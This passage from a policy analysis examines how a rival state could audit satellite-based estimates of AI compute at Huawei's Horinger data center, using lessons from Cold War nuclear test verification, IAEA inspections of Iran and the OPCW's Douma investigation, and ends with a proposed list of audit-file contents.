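Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei had made enough chips. They estimate that it had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger had used 11% of them by August. This check can rule out an estimate that exceeds the supply, but it can't confirm the type of chip, because they inferred the type from the same sales estimates. To prevent this kind of circularity elsewhere, Epoch AI avoids estimating xAI's data centers from its figures for the chips xAI owns, because those figures come from its own analysis of the data centers.

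### Building the range

The chain consists of multiplications and divisions, so a lognormal error is a reasonable choice. On that scale, 80% of errors lie within 1.28 standard deviations and 90% within 1.645. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 then gives the standard deviation of the logarithm and the factor for a 90% range:

ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.263

e^(1.645 × 0.263) = 1.54

Dividing and multiplying 81,000 by 1.54 gives a 90% range of about 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. This range covers only the error in IT power, assuming the rest of the calculation is exact.

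Suppose the error from the type of chip has a log standard deviation of 0.2, so that 90% of such errors are within a factor of about 1.4. The value is illustrative, but Epoch AI's own records suggest that it isn't too large. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI believes uses the 910C, and lists 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts. That is 557 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 at Horinger. At the higher ratio, Horinger would have 95,000 H100e.

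If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.263² + 0.2²) = 0.330

e^(1.645 × 0.330) = 1.72

The range widens to about 47,000–139,000. Cottier and Bye's 90% range is 36,000–141,000. Their lower bound is smaller, possibly because they allowed more for empty racks or weaker chips.

If an agreement limited any one site to 100,000 H100e, the limit would be 0.64 standard deviations above the central estimate, because ln(100 ÷ 81) is 0.211 and 0.211 ÷ 0.330 is 0.64. The chance that Horinger exceeds 100,000 H100e is therefore about 26%, which is "unlikely" on both the American and the British scales. A lognormal curve fitted to the ends of Cottier and Bye's range would give 21%.

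### What may not carry over to China

The occupancy figure is the riskiest assumption because it is an average for a district that contains other companies' data centers. Huawei's own buildings could be much fuller or emptier. The table shows how changing this and other assumptions affects the result.

| Case | Central estimate | Chance of exceeding 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 81,000 | 26% |
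| 80% of power errors within a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.4 | 81,000 | 31% |
| Racks 60% full | 64,000 | 9% |
| Racks completely full | 107,000 | 58% |
| The fourth building also running | 104,000 | 55% |

Making the cooling model noticeably less accurate adds only five points, but assuming the racks are full changes the finding from "unlikely" to "likely". Satellite images can't establish how full they are, so another week of work on Horinger would be best spent investigating occupancy.

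The cooling model may also be less accurate in China. Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, so much of the experience behind the model is probably American. The Federation of American Scientists also drew its guide to recognizing data centers mainly from American sites, and it calls the patterns it describes guidelines rather than strict rules. Chinese manufacturers may make towers that remove more or less heat for their size. Climate also matters, because an evaporative tower works better in dry air. At Omaha, Epoch AI could compare its result with a permit, but public filings vary a great deal between countries.

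The server overhead figure of 1.74 is also borrowed, in this case from an Nvidia server. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes an older database of computing clusters, uses 1.82 for a similar purpose and notes that Epoch AI couldn't find the power rating of some Chinese chips.

As a rough check, Abilene's 103 megawatts for 50,000 chips, divided by the IT overhead of 1.14, implies about 130 kilowatts for a 72-chip Nvidia server. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that Huawei's 384-chip system draws 4.1 times as much, or about 530 kilowatts. With the IT overhead added back, that is 1.58 kilowatts per chip, compared with the 1.50 implied by Epoch AI's figures for Horinger. Using the higher number would reduce the chip count by only about 5%, so the borrowed overhead seems to introduce little error.

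The type of chip matters more, and its effect will soon grow. Epoch AI expects a fifth AI building to start operating in 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips in use, after allowing for empty racks. It would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or 274 per megawatt, compared with 476 for the current chips. An estimate that assumed the current chips would overstate the building's computing capacity by about 70%.

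A dispute could also arise over what "170 megawatts" means. Epoch AI estimates capacity, and it notes that data centers typically consume an average of 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Huawei could therefore publish a genuine electricity bill showing average use well below 170 megawatts without proving the estimate wrong. The record should use the word "capacity" whenever it gives the figure.

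### Confidence labels and the final wording

Epoch AI labels some entries in its database "#confident", "#likely" or "#speculative". The labels apply to who owns the chips, who uses them, and which project a site belongs to. For example, Epoch is confident that Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, thinks OpenAI likely uses Fairwater, and calls Google DeepMind's use of Omaha speculative. Its guide doesn't tie the labels to percentages, and it doesn't apply them to power or computing capacity. A reader who saw "Huawei #confident" next to "81,000 H100e" could easily think the label also covered the number.

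Two other fields are more useful for an audit. For each set of chips, Epoch AI records separately whether the type and the number came from a company disclosure or an estimate. For the newer chips at Abilene, both are estimates. Epoch AI noticed slightly larger chillers on otherwise identical buildings and inferred that Oracle had installed the B300, which uses more power than its predecessor. Labeling cooling overhead and rack occupancy the same way would show readers where Horinger's total is weakest.

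A short statement of the finding could read:

"We estimate that the AI chips operating at Huawei's Horinger campus as of November 6, 2026 had a capacity of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 47,000 to 139,000. The total is unlikely (about 26%) to have exceeded 100,000. The cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, but we inferred the type of chip from estimated sales. We also assume that 76% of the racks were full, the reported average for the area. If all of them were full, the chance that the total exceeded 100,000 would be about 58%. We expect a fourth building to start operating around December 22, which would raise the central estimate to 104,000."

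## How rival states have checked each other's technical estimates

Epoch AI developed its cooling model largely using American sites, and the model may not suit data centers in Inner Mongolia. American officials had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they used a formula from Nevada to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Without a correction, the formula made the largest Soviet tests look about four times as big as they were, and the two governments argued about the results for more than a decade.

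### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

Each side had to judge the other's tests from a distance. An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth, and seismologists express their amplitude as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then work out the yield, in kilotons, from a formula of this kind:

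magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. American seismologists knew yields mainly for tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. The US government kept its constants secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a version for large Nevada explosions equivalent to a = 3.96 and b = 0.8.

The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so a Soviet explosion produced a higher magnitude than an American one of the same yield. In a 1988 report, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Evernden and Marsh put it at 0.45.

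These small differences matter because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, and an error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows the yields that Evernden and Marsh's formula gives for that magnitude after different corrections.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
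| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, the middle of OTA's range | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value | 175 kilotons |

Even the last figure is above the limit. Evernden and Marsh thought that slight errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess. Later work by the seismologist Lynn Sykes supports them. Sykes fitted a formula to the Soviet site itself, and it gives a yield of about 150 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2.

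American officials had early warning of the problem from one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the rock was colder than in Nevada. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*.

### "Likely" violations

In April 1976, the US Air Force office that monitors foreign nuclear tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield formula needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

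If the true difference was 0.45 and the government subtracted 0.2, a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons would have looked like a test of about 310 kilotons. A military planner may have good reason to prefer a deliberately high estimate, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. The Reagan administration used these estimates to accuse the Soviet Union repeatedly of "likely" violations.

Other evidence suggested a larger correction. Surface waves largely bypass the hot rock, so seismologists could use them as a separate check. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found uncorrected P-wave yields three to four times the surface-wave yields. OTA reproduced calculations for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35 and surface waves where possible. The yields ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 150.

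About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed the yield limit, depending on the method. OTA's *Executive Summary* points out that about as many American tests also appeared to be over the limit when analysts applied the same method. If a country tests right up to a limit, about half of its largest tests will measure slightly above it, even if the country complies.

Officials also misused the error range. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and an equal chance of being measured above 600, so a country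 that wanted to cheat could not count on errors in its favor.

In June 1988, the director of the US arms control agency gave Congress a particularly weak argument for calling a Soviet violation likely. He said the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that the United States could not yet do so. The same reasoning would imply that any country whose tests are hard to measure is probably cheating.

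The Soviet government could not check the American calculation, because the constants were secret. American scientists could not calibrate the formula properly, because the Soviet Union had published almost no yields. To help with calibration, the treaty's protocol required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The United States did not ratify, so the exchange did not take place for 12 years. Many experts also doubted that it would help, because the protocol gave neither side a way to confirm the other's figures.

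### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

The estimate also depends on the rock and on the analyst's choices, although the administration described this as a direct measurement. For one American test of 62 kilotons in granite, the average estimate was 110 kilotons when analysts used 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 kilotons when they used a narrower window of 3.7 milliseconds. They knew from earlier tests in similar rock which window to choose.

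Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that they agreed on one explosion at each country's test site, with both sides measuring the yield there. The Nevada explosion took place in August 1988 and the Soviet one on September 14. By agreement, both yields were to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

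For the Soviet explosion, the American team's on-site measurements gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet team's gave 122. These figures come from the *New York Times*, because neither government released them. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, got 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using formulas they had already derived. That is a close match, but one explosion can't show how often the method would do as well.

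According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The State Department replied that the explosion had complied with the treaty. This may well have been true, since the method's normal error was 30%. The Soviet news agency TASS reported an American "violation" and added that Soviet seismologists had measured the explosion from far away at 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

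The two governments finally exchanged data under the protocol in June 1988. As part of ratification, each also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

The experiment did not settle which method was better. On the day of the Soviet explosion, the Reagan administration declared that the two tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). OTA had already concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate once the Soviet site was calibrated. Van der Vink and Paine accuse the administration of promoting CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban, for which the method would be useless because it requires advance notice of an explosion. Paine's employer, the Natural Resources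 Defense Council, was a party to the dispute, having helped to set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union and sued the US government to obtain the exchanged yields.

One explosion could not calibrate yield estimates for the whole site. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) divided the main testing area into three parts. Explosions in the northeast measured 0.145 magnitude units lower than explosions of equal yield in the southwest, enough to make the estimated yield about a third too low.

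The governments could now use the yields they had exchanged to check each other's estimates, but the yields remained secret, so outsiders couldn't check either government. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet Union had permitted the release of the yields, while a former American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed on it. The best public evidence came from Soviet scientists, who published the yields of many explosions from 1961 to 1972. Sykes fitted a formula without using those figures and found that its estimates agreed closely with them. For two tests in 1972, for example, he estimated 154 and 138 kilotons, and the published yields were 165 and 140. Ringdal (1989) compared four of the published yields with Norwegian seismic records and found that one type of regional wave matched them much more closely than P waves did.

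Sykes then recalculated the yields of Soviet tests from 1976 to mid-1988. Five of his estimates exceeded the limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons, but he judged all of them consistent with compliance. He conceded that seismologists still could not reliably detect an excess of 10% or less. Known yields from the Soviet site had narrowed the dispute from tests at twice the limit to differences of a few kilotons.

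### Giving every state the same data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, gives every member state the same measurements. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the center collects data from more than 300 monitoring facilities and distributes them in raw and analyzed form. Its standard bulletins list the time, place and size of each event with error estimates, such as an ellipse on the map that probably contains the true location. A government that distrusts a bulletin can repeat the analysis from the original recordings.

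Under the treaty text in the CTBTO (2023) booklet, a Technical Secretariat processes and reports the data but does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. An Executive Council of 51 states considers any concern about compliance. The treaty is not in force, because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so for now each state makes its own judgment.

On February 6, 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of muffling it by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "completely groundless".

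CTBTO (2026) responded the same day that its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) also quotes the organization's head, Robert Floyd, as saying that the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On February 17, a second statement from CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and gave their coordinates. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and Floyd said these data alone could not establish the cause. The two statements are compatible, but it would have been better to mention the small events in the first one, because a suspicious reader could think the organization had found them only after journalists asked again.

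NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the region at the same time. It said the pattern could fit an explosion, but that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

An American official gave the magnitude as about 2.75, which would mean a yield of about 6 tonnes for an ordinary explosion under Sykes's formula for the Soviet site. Liang cites a scientific review which found that a cavity in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the same signal could also come from a hidden explosion of roughly 125 to 250 tonnes. These figures are only illustrative because the formula is based on much larger explosions at a different site. The signal could also have come from an earthquake.

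Because the United States had published a time and a magnitude, other seismologists could look for the event and confirm that something had happened. They could not check the claim about a cavity. An on-site inspection might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

### Iran and the documents it could not see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, draws its own conclusions. Its analysts start with each state's declarations and inspection results. They add open sources, such as scientific papers and commercial satellite images, and information from other governments, some of it from intelligence services. Under its statute, the agency invites members to supply any information they think would help.

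On November 8, 2011, the IAEA published a report with an annex on possible military aspects of Iran's nuclear program. The agency based much of the annex on more than a thousand pages of documents that a member state had supplied in 2005. It said more than ten states had provided information, and that it had also used its own investigations, open sources and Iran's statements. It considered the material credible overall, partly because the sources were consistent with one another. It concluded that Iran had worked on developing a nuclear explosive device under a structured program before the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued.

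Iran called the documents forgeries and objected that it had never received the originals. The objection had some basis, since the IAEA had acknowledged in 2008 that it did not possess some of the documents it had seen and so could not give them to Iran. Without the originals, Iran's specialists could not examine the files for signs of tampering or ask who had held them.

The annex also didn't identify the states or show which of them had supplied each item, so a reader could not tell how many of the sources were independent.

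Iran kept evidence from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). From early 2012, the agency asked to visit a building at the Parchin military site where it suspected Iran had tested explosives. Iran did not allow samples from the building until September 2015. By then satellite images had shown extensive demolition and construction there, which the agency said had seriously weakened its ability to verify what had happened. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, that this work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and some technical skills, and that there were no credible signs of it after 2009. Iran could still object that it had never seen the evidence against it.

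A broader argument followed over how the IAEA uses such material. The agency had been developing its "state-level concept", under which it plans inspections around everything it knows about a country instead of applying the same routine to every similar facility. Russia and several other members feared that a few governments with large intelligence services could steer inspections toward their rivals. They wanted the agency to base its conclusions on facts that its own inspectors had established.

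The IAEA's staff replied at length in August 2014. They said they assess the reliability of information from third parties, compare it with other evidence and give the state concerned a chance to explain any discrepancy, and that the agency alone decides what to conclude. These safeguards are sensible, but a state that doubts the agency's objectivity has to take most of them on trust. The reply did not give an accused state a right to see the original documents. Such a right would probably have discouraged governments from sharing them.

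### Douma and the missing disagreement

On April 7, 2018, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling. In March 2019 they reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible.

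In May 2019, a group of British academics published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked on the case in Syria. He thought people had more probably placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If he was right, someone might have staged the attack. The official report did not mention Henderson's assessment and used calculations by three outside experts, which supported a fall from above. Later leaks showed that a second inspector had complained in 2018 about the editing of an interim report.

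Russia and Syria used the leaks to attack the whole investigation. In January 2020, Russia arranged for Henderson to speak by video at an informal meeting of UN Security Council members. Readers who had seen no disagreement in the report could now suspect that the OPCW had hidden it for political reasons, although the leaks did not show that the official finding was wrong, since a dissenting inspector can be mistaken.

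The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the finding. He said in May 2019 that Henderson's document pointed to who might be responsible, which was outside the investigators' mandate. He added that Henderson had been free to submit it to a new team with the power to name the attackers. After an inquiry into the leaks, Arias said in February 2020 that neither Henderson nor the second inspector was a whistleblower. He said Henderson had not been on the fact-finding team and had written his assessment without all the evidence. The second inspector had left the organization in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done.

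Those are substantial answers. If Henderson lacked important evidence, his conclusion deserves less weight. But the mandate only prevented the investigators from naming a culprit. They could still have described the technical disagreement over how the cylinders got there and explained why they preferred the outside experts' calculations.

In January 2023, the new team reported that it had checked the possibility of staging against samples, witness statements and simulations of the cylinders' fall, and had rejected it. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. By then, Russia had been citing Henderson's assessment for more than three years, and the OPCW's first detailed public discussion of possible staging looked like a response to a leak.

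## What a rival state would need to audit a compute estimate

An audit file contains the evidence, assumptions, calculations and review notes that let an outsider check a finding. It should prevent surprises like the Douma leak. What it must include depends on how deeply the outsider wants to check.

### Three levels of audit

The names for the three levels come from the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The center is an American nonprofit that promotes openness in research.

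Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. Chinese specialists would open the spreadsheet for Huawei's Horinger campus, follow each formula and see whether they also got 81,000 H100e. They could find typing mistakes, wrong conversions and missing steps, but they could not tell whether 76% of the racks are full.

In a robustness check, auditors use the same data but make their own defensible choices. They would recount the cooling units in the same satellite images, choose their own cooling overhead and see how much the total changed. This shows whether the result depends on one analyst's preferences. It would not catch a false source, because the auditors would be relying on the same source.

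Replication means testing the claim with new evidence, such as a thermal image, an electricity bill or a visit. Only replication can expose a false input that all the earlier analysts shared. If the new answer is different, the auditors still have to work out which answer is wrong, or whether the site has changed in the meantime.

An estimate can pass one check and fail another. A research program called SCORE applied all three checks to published social science, and the Center for Open Science reports that the results were only modestly correlated.

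The reproduction results are the most useful for deciding what to put in the file. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data and code behind 600 papers and found neither for 430 of them. When they had both, they exactly reproduced 75% of the papers they tested. That fell to 43% when they had only the data, and to 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. The data-only group was small, at about 22 papers, and researchers who share their code may also be more careful. Still, a written description of a method is a poor substitute for the code.

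### Agreeing on the unit

Two governments can't compare estimates until they agree on what they are counting. China's official total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing, was 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The official figure is for calculations on 16-bit numbers (FP16), while Epoch AI's H100-equivalent unit (H100e) is based on 8-bit calculations, which an H100 does twice as fast.

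Dividing the Chinese total by the H100's 16-bit peak gives 2.2 million H100s. An analyst who missed the "FP16" and divided by the 8-bit peak would get 1.1 million. This mistake is easy to make because reports often omit the label. For example, the Xinhua Daily Telegraph headline *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), about the total for March, leaves it out.

Older Chinese totals use yet another basis. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 268 EFLOPS for September 2024, but in FP32 (32-bit numbers) and for all of China's data centers. A reader who compared that figure directly with the one for June 2026 would conclude that capacity had grown eightfold in 21 months. The paper's regional table includes 22.8 EFLOPS in FP32 for one cluster, 31 in FP16 for another region, and 50.6 for the Horinger area with no precision stated.

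The two sides also have to agree on which chips count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes about 1 million H100e in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, so its estimate without them is about 1.8 million. China's official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, as reported in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). If that was also in FP16, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is far below ChinaTalk's full estimate, but the estimate without the overseas chips is only 13% higher than the official figure. The1 close match may be partly luck, since the official total might not include smuggled chips, for example.

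H100e is also a poor measure of a chip's value for some uses. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, yet it counts as only about 0.15 H100e. A limit set in H100e would therefore barely restrict it.

A limit on IT power would be easier to check from outside than a limit on compute. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the compute estimate for Huawei's Wuhu data center from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Epoch AI had revised the chip mix in its estimate, but its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. But newer chips usually do more work per megawatt, so a fixed power limit would allow more compute over time. The best solution is to record both H100e and megawatts and state which one the agreement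 limits.

### When a difference becomes a dispute

Competent people often get different answers from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used one dataset to test whether soccer referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 100 published studies, each reanalysed by at least five independent analysts. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a narrow tolerance, and 57% did within a tolerance four times as wide. The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of the reanalyses and found the opposite effect in 2%.

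The choice of test similarly affects replication rates. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported a significant result in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims, or 55%. It also compared 13 ways of defining success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. If two governments choose a definition only after seeing the results, each will prefer the one that suits it.

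These studies are about people's behavior, not cooling equipment, so the percentages don't carry over to data centers. For an estimate like Horinger's, the two sides can calculate a tolerance from the error range. Suppose two teams estimate the same site, and each team's error has the log standard deviation s of 0.33 from the Horinger calculation. If the correlation between their errors is r, then nine times out of ten the larger estimate will be no more than this many times the smaller:

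e^(1.645 × s × √(2(1 − r)))

| What the second team does | Assumed r | Normal difference, up to a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the calculation with the same inputs | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reanalyzes the same file with its own choices | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Uses new evidence but a similar method | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Uses new evidence and an unrelated method | 0 | 2.2 |

The two sides could reasonably treat a larger difference as a dispute. In the first row, any difference beyond rounding comes from a mistake that someone should find and correct. If Huawei published the true figure, only the outside estimate would contain error, and the normal difference would be a factor of 1.7.

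A close match between two estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's total came from counting chips, and a colleague's separate estimate, based on demand for AI models, was nearly the same. If the second estimate was as uncertain as the first, a difference of up to a factor of 2 would have been normal. They probably agreed so closely by chance, so the range should stay wide.

The values of r in the table are guesses. Before any dispute, each side could give one file to several analysts and measure how much their answers vary. Each side should use more than one analyst anyway. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), 41 of the 55 findings that changed under other defensible choices were each found by only one analyst. Someone then has to decide which alternatives are sensible. A medical expert examined five of the most serious-looking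 cases from one AI agent. Two relied on choices that were probably worse than the original ones, and the other three only slightly qualified the conclusions.

*Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that estimates from reanalyses of the same data are not independent, so ten reanalyses of one file that agree do not count as ten confirmations.

A normal difference between estimates can still matter politically. Suppose an agreement limits a site to 100,000 H100e, and two teams estimate 81,000 and 104,000. The estimates differ by a factor of only 1.3, but the first team would put the chance of a violation at 26% and the second at 55%. The governments should therefore also agree on how high that chance must be before one accuses the other. If they chose 95%, a team using this method would need a central estimate of 172,000, so a site could exceed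 the limit by 50% without giving the other side enough evidence to accuse its owner.

### What goes into the file

An audit file for a compute estimate needs nine items:

- The exact claim, with its date and unit. "Chips installed" and "chips in use" are different claims, and both could be correct.
- A source register, which lists who produced each item, when the investigator saved it and the hash of the saved copy, together with the search log. Auditors can then confirm that they have the same material and look for what the search missed.
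- An assumption table with a range for each value, so that auditors can substitute their own. The entry for Horinger's racks might be "76% full; plausible range 60 to 100%".
- The model's code and the data used to fit it, because auditors may not be able to rebuild the model from a description.
- The source-dependency diagram, so that nobody counts one press release as four sources.
- The likelihood and 90% range, with the main weakness in plain words and the evidence that would change the estimate.
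- Rejected alternatives, with reasons. If the rival raises one of them later, other governments can see that the investigators had already considered it.
- Review notes, including any disagreement that remains. The rival may learn of it from a leak otherwise.
- A change log with the old value, the new value and the reason. One report about a smuggling case moved ChinaTalk's estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and a reader who saw only the two totals might suspect manipulation.

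The table compares this list with the three sets of rules and with what Epoch AI publishes.

| Item | Berkeley Protocol | Bellingcat and GLAN | ODNI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, date, unit | Research question and results | Location, date and key findings | Clear main message, with timing | Yes |
| Source register | Yes, with search terms | Yes, with saved pages and hashes | Yes, but no search log | Selected sources |
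| Assumptions with ranges | Assumptions behind the search | No | Key assumptions, no ranges | Default values, few ranges |
| Code and data | Methods in enough detail to repeat | Steps of the visual analysis | Description of methods | Formulas and a spreadsheet for each site |
| Dependency diagram | No | No, but a search for the earliest copy | No | No, but a note on circular data |
| Likelihood and range | No scale | Forbidden | Likelihood and confidence | General error factor; labels for owners, users and projects |
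| Rejected alternatives | Exculpatory evidence | Exculpatory evidence and official statements | Yes | Sometimes, in notes |
| Review and dissent | Peer review, in a footnote | Internal queries | Significant differences between agencies | No field for it |
| Change log | Chain of custody for evidence | Earlier drafts | Changes in judgment, with reasons | Yes, mostly without reasons |

Someone who followed all three sets of rules as far as possible would have well-preserved evidence, clear alternatives and an explanation of every change. They would still lack ranges for the assumptions, the model's code and a diagram of the sources, which a rival's engineers would ask for first. These omissions are understandable because the UN, Bellingcat and GLAN, and ODNI were not writing mainly for people who estimate physical quantities.

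### How Epoch AI's material measures up

Epoch AI makes its estimates fairly easy to reproduce. All 96 sites in its database have a calculations spreadsheet, and *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) lets anyone download and reuse the data for free if they give credit.

The main weakness is that the database gives a single value rather than a range for each site's power and computing capacity. Cottier and Bye gave a range for Horinger in their article, but someone who downloads the data won't see it. Epoch AI could fix this without inventing a new system, because it already defines confidence in terms of 90% intervals in its database of AI models, as that database's *Changelog* shows.

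Epoch AI records changes in two places. The automatic list has 404 entries and includes the November cut in Horinger's estimate from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e, but not the reason for it. A separate *Changelog* explains a few revisions well. In April 2026, for example, an industry expert said that several buildings at Meta's Prometheus site did not hold the AI chips Epoch AI had assumed, and Epoch AI reduced the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The explanation doesn't name the expert, so a rival state would have to take the expert's claim on trust.

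The Federation of American Scientists says in a report that Epoch AI's methodology is public but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. The report's writer had worked on Epoch AI's database as a fellow, so the criticism is well informed. It is now only partly fair, because Epoch AI describes what chillers, generators and substations look like and outlines them in example images. But it gives no rule for doubtful cases, such as how to tell a cooling tower from an air-cooled condenser. Epoch AI itself confused the two at Microsoft's Fairwater site, and an auditor reanalyzing the same image could easily do the same.

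### Teaching the other side to hide

An operator who knows that analysts count cooling fans may put them indoors. This is already possible to some extent. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks use more power, but a state that wants to hide its compute might accept the extra cost.

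Publication can also make sources disappear. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which covers another of its databases, explains that Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Epoch AI did this after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. Trusted researchers may ask for the full data.

Rounding chip counts and withholding site names make an audit nearly impossible. Rounding turns 14,900 chips into 10,000, an error of almost a factor of 1.5, which is about as large as the whole 90% error range for a site's power. Without a name, nobody can find the site and check it. These precautions may make sense for a research institute that depends on Chinese web pages, but a government can't accuse a rival over a site it refuses to identify.

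The investigators could publish their method but keep one technique secret, to detect whether an operator starts hiding equipment. They could use its findings to request an inspection, but not to prove a violation. An agreement could also prohibit concealment. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by each side's own technical means, which included satellites. It could be difficult to write a similar clause for data centers that distinguishes hiding a cooling tower from putting a roof over it for ordinary reasons.

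### Images and sources that investigators can't share

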